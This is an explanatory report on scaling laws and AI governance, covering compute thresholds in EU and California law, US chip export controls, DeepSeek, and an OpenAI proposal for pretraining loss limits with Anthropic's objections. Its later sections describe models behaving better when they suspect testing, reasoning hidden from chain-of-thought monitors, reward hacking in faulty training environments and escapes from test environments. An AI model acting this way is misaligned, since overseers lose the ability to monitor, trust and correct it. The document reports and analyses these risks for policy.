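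These cases make raw compute a poor way to rank models from different years. Effective compute corrects for this by counting a small model's performance beyond what its raw compute would predict as a gain in efficiency. Researchers can measure that gain only after they have seen how well the model performs, so a forecaster has to guess it in advance.

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calculates how much depends on that guess. In his model, a developer spends the same resources every year, while efficiency doubles β times a year. With the exponent he uses for illustration, the formula gives these reductions in the reducible loss after ten years:

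| Efficiency doubles | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|
| Never | 14% |
| Every two years | 25% |
| Every year | 37% |
| Every six months | 57% |

All four rows use the same scaling law, so knowing that law precisely is not enough to predict a date. Lu's calculation is theoretical. He takes the doubling rate as given and treats efficiency as independent of scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

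### When AI does the research

AI 2027 and Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness both forecast that AI will break the trend by speeding up research. Aschenbrenner suggests that millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, that would be a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. When Tom Davidson added a less extreme speedup from automated research to Cotra's model in 2023, the median forecast moved from 2053 to 2043.

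The evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research was thin when AI Futures Project reviewed it in February 2026. AI 2027 forecasts that AI research will run 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial of tools from early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI. In a more recent survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was a twofold speed-up in coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo inferred a much smaller speed-up for research as a whole, because faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for computing power to run experiments. A survey measures what people believe about their own productivity, and these results provide little evidence about the stronger models released later in 2026.

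Gundlach's findings suggest another reason for delay. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, automated researchers could propose thousands of them and still have no cheap way to find out which ones work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

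With A and T both at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A alone to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000, but raising T to 1,000 as well increases it to a million. Under this formula, a burst of automated research would produce good algorithms that developers could not use until they had built more data centres.

But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because compute was growing so fast that those were the ones worth looking for. If compute stopped growing, researchers, or the AI systems that replace them, could look for methods that work well with the compute they have. Past data can't show how much they would find, because AI developers have not yet had to work for long without more compute.

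## Compute thresholds, export controls and loss limits: rules that rely on scaling

Computing power is easier to monitor in advance than capability, which regulators can test only after a developer has built the model. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and the rule C ≈ 6ND gives the run's approximate total compute before it starts. If capability follows compute, a government can count chips to identify which developers to watch and restrict chip sales to hold back a rival.

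The European Union and California used this reasoning to decide which models to regulate, and the United States used it to decide which chips China may buy. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to debate a limit based on loss instead of compute. That proposal relies much more on the scaling laws than the compute thresholds and export controls do.

### Two legal thresholds and a worked example

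Under the EU AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and reduce the risks it finds. It must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks, for example because of their test results or number of users.

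California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, according to 机器之心.

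Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its training compute is

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

so it crosses the European threshold but reaches only 36 per cent of the Californian one. The table compares it with three others, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024.

| Model | Training compute | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California)? |
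|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion parameters, 45 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 9.0 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, but only the active ones count towards its compute.

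Both laws count pretraining and later training. If the developer of the first model used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, still below California's threshold. Neither law counts the compute later used to answer customers' queries, though it can affect how well a model like o1 performs.

### Whether compute is a good filter

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2028, which is below even the European threshold. Training budgets also grow, so more models exceed the threshold each year, but it can still miss models with abilities that once required a run above it.

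Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, criticised the thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. Small models often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did better on common tests than Falcon with 180 billion, although it used only about a fifth of the training compute. Hooker recommended updating thresholds as the field changes, and using an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

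Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended a narrower use of compute two months earlier, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk. But regulators can measure it cheaply, know it before training and check it from outside, and developers can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. They concluded that regulators should use a threshold only to identify models that need further scrutiny, then test the finished model to decide what its developer has to do.

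If a harmless model exceeds a compute threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, but a company that can afford the training run can afford those. Based on the cost DeepSeek reported for V3, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly $17 million and a run of 10^26 FLOP roughly $170 million. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a more serious mistake, so the European Commission's power to designate smaller models matters.

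The evidence from 2026 supports Hooker's doubts about the level of the thresholds. Most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety plan if even one of its models exceeds that threshold, but it has to publish reports only on new models above the threshold.

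Anthropic has urged lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. That would cover many of the models the current threshold misses, but if efficiency triples every year, the change would offset only about two years of efficiency gains.

### US controls on chip exports to China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing military uses in particular. The strategic reasoning is that China has plenty of engineers, electricity and data but depends on foreign technology for the best chips, so a shortage of chips would hold back its models.

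The rules have changed several times. The first version restricted chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower links. In October 2023, the US stopped considering link speed, which blocked sales of the H800 to China. Since then, the main measure has been a chip's total processing performance, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

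| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3.4 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4.0 | Allowed under the 2023 rules; licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4.8 | Eligible for case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8.0 | Too powerful for case-by-case review |

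The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review to chips with performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second. It also made the permitted volume of sales to China depend on the same product's US sales. For more powerful chips, officials would still refuse a licence by default.

The H20 shows how a rule designed around training compute can miss other uses. It does arithmetic at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed, so it is poor for pretraining. But text generation is often limited by how fast a chip can read data from memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The H20 therefore suits reasoning models, which write long answers, and the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts. A year after the 2023 rule, o1 showed how much those uses could matter.

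The US also planned to control models themselves. A rule from January 2025 would have required licences to export the parameters of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months for $5.6 million. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this cost excludes earlier research and experiments. V3 did about as well as the largest Llama 3 model on many tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to o1 in mathematics and programming, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

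Critics concluded that the controls had failed, or had even pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters replied that Nvidia had sold the H800 legally, so V3 was weak evidence of what China could do without such chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the industry's usual yearly fall in costs.

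The comparison with Llama 3 doesn't fit that last argument well. V3 came out five months later, and if efficiency triples each year, it should have improved only about 1.6-fold in that time. But Meta had chosen a simpler design that used all 405 billion parameters for every token, so Llama 3 was easy to beat on efficiency.

The significance of DeepSeek's results for export controls depends on the controls' purpose. V3 is strong evidence against controls meant to stop China from reaching a particular level of capability, because better methods keep lowering the compute required. It is weaker evidence against controls meant to preserve a lead, because DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company with ten times the chips could use them too and still have ten times the effective compute. The most direct test would be to see what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to chips,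 but nobody can observe that.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the US, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American laboratories closely. Chinese developers can train on American models' answers, reuse proven methods, and obtain smuggled chips or stolen secrets. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI measured, a 6.5-month lag is a gap of about 3.6-fold in effective compute, and a 13.5-month lag is a gap of about 14-fold. Following the leader would then give Chinese developers the equivalent of about four times as much effective compute, an advantage that chip controls do little to remove.

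The size of the lead also matters for proposals to slow down, or "pace", AI development. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. ChinaTalk is more optimistic, partly because each step in capability requires multiplying the compute. At the same growth rate, a laboratory that gave up half its compute would fall back by only three and a half months, provided its efficiency kept improving as before. ChinaTalk also expects that if American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap would probably persist.

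In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that a wider lead would persuade anyone to slow down. People in Washington told her that stricter export controls would put the US far enough ahead to slow down, but none of them could say how far was enough. She thinks many are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek and treat China's strengths in other areas as signs of a hidden advantage in AI. Stricter controls might therefore widen the lead without producing the restraint some of their supporters hope for.

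### OpenAI's proposal for a loss limit

Export controls and legal thresholds both use compute as a proxy for capability. Jakub Pachocki's November 2026 article for OpenAI instead proposes limits based on loss and other measurements of the model itself. Developers would agree on common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a suitable milestone, reported by The Free Press Journal, is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit, states clearly what developers must achieve before passing it, and eventually adds a series of further limits.

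Pachocki worries that AI could soon speed up research on pretraining, with a rush of advances "as soon as 2027". He expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to work less well as models get better at noticing when they are being tested. AI will also help with safety research, but he doubts this will be fast enough.

He chooses loss because it summarises a wide range of abilities in one number and keeps distinguishing between models for longer than ordinary tests do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

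Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. Companies use different test texts and training data, the loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, it doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

### Kaplan's three objections

On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic. He agreed that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, but argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

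Loss doesn't measure the capability that reinforcement learning adds. A loss limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 is more capable. Pachocki had conceded the general point, but this example shows that a loss limit can rank models in the wrong order of capability.

Kaplan's next objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people are rewarded for meeting it. Developers normally want a low loss, but a limit would give them a reason to report a higher one. 机器之心 lists several ways Kaplan thinks they could raise it without weakening the final product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add other training objectives, or use a method such as text diffusion that doesn't train directly on next-token loss. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so developers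 would lose almost nothing by making it worse. To score worse on a broad index of capabilities, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would find the lie more easily than an inflated loss.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A company could train a capable model never to use the letter Z. On any text that contains a Z, the model's loss would be infinite. A milder version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose 1 per cent of the tokens in a test contain a Z, and a model with a loss of 0.732 gives each of them a probability of one in a billion, a penalty of 20.7 nats. Its loss on the whole test becomes

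0.99 × 0.732 + 0.01 × 20.7 = 0.93

which is worse than GPT-4's 0.91. An auditor would notice this trick and could undo it with a little extra training. Less obvious cases would be harder to judge, because companies also have legitimate reasons to change their training objective or vocabulary.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make models less safe, because companies would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper pretrained models. They might also move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), and an error in one of them can reward a model for raising its score without doing the task. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence linking faulty environments to some recent incidents.

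Kaplan also published the results of automated checks for misaligned behaviour in four models that went through post-training at the same time.

| Model, from smallest to largest pretrained model | Misalignment score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve with the size of the pretrained model, but this only weakly supports the objection. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be under test and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also omits the case he fears most, a small pretrained model with far more reinforcement learning than usual.

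A stronger pretrained model also carries a risk, because it can do more of its reasoning internally, where a monitor that reads the chain of thought can't follow it. Kaplan accepts that OpenAI has found models doing more without written reasoning as their loss falls, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models did. IT之家 reports that his answer is to strengthen the monitoring models along with the models they watch. This might catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a test environment, but Pachocki doubts that monitors would keep up.

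### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the finished model's score on a broad capability index and direct tests of whether the model can evade monitoring. Developers would also track how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved.

Two procedures would support these measures. First, independent evaluators with employee-level access would work inside each company and test its unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Second, after training a new frontier model, a company would wait some days before using it to develop more capable AI, so that evaluators had time to examine it.

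This proposal covers more of what could go wrong, and its tests of monitoring measure the danger much more directly than loss does. But it provides less of the advance notice that made loss attractive, because developers can measure loss during pretraining, whereas they need a finished model for an index score or a test of evasion.

### Reactions from METR and others

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's figures and called the measure a natural one for setting limits, according to Mowshowitz. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus was unsure whether it was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering a compute threshold to capture such gains, while a loss limit includes them automatically.

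Mowshowitz shares Pachocki's doubts about post-training and about comparing companies, so he would start by tracking the trend within each company. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about comparisons because they think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

Larsen and colleagues worry most that researchers would keep finding better methods while a loss limit was in force, so capability could jump if a company later broke the limit or the industry relaxed it. If OpenAI's research kept lowering loss at its recent pace of 0.156 a year during a six-month limit at 0.70, its next model could have a loss of about 0.62. The jump would probably be smaller in practice, because some ideas can be shown to work only in large training runs. To reduce this risk, Larsen and colleagues would also limit research on pretraining methods. They add that almost every way of slowing AI development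 has a version of this problem.

For example, UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei has postponed pretraining of Anthropic's next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen safety and security. Smaller research projects continue, and he acknowledges they will make up for part of the delay.

Larsen and colleagues conclude that a loss limit would be good, but not as good as other proposals for slowing AI development. They think today's pretrained models may already be strong enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would also need other limits. Hindustan Times questions who would sign up, since Anthropic now has public shareholders and developers of open-weight models might refuse a shared cap.

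### How much a rule has to know

A legal threshold can work with a rough ordering of models, as long as most models far below the line are less dangerous than most models far above it. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to be more capable than one trained with 5 × 10^25. Export controls rely on a slightly stronger assumption, that a shortage of chips will still mean weaker models several years later. This holds only if a rival can't make up the difference with better methods or by copying.

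Setting a fixed safety limit requires knowing which dangerous abilities appear at which loss, and how much ability later training can add. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level. A first limit at 0.70, where Pachocki expects the next surprises to begin, would therefore rest on a guess that this level is close enough to the danger to justify stopping, but far enough away to be safe.

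A loss limit can still be useful without that knowledge if its purpose is to gain time. Larsen and colleagues support one for this reason, because they think developers should slow down now, whatever the exact loss. But then the number is negotiable, and a company that wants a slightly lower limit can fairly ask for evidence against it. OpenAI registered predictions of GPT-4's programming scores before the model was finished. It could begin to supply such evidence by registering in advance which dangerous tasks it expects its next model to manage at the predicted loss.
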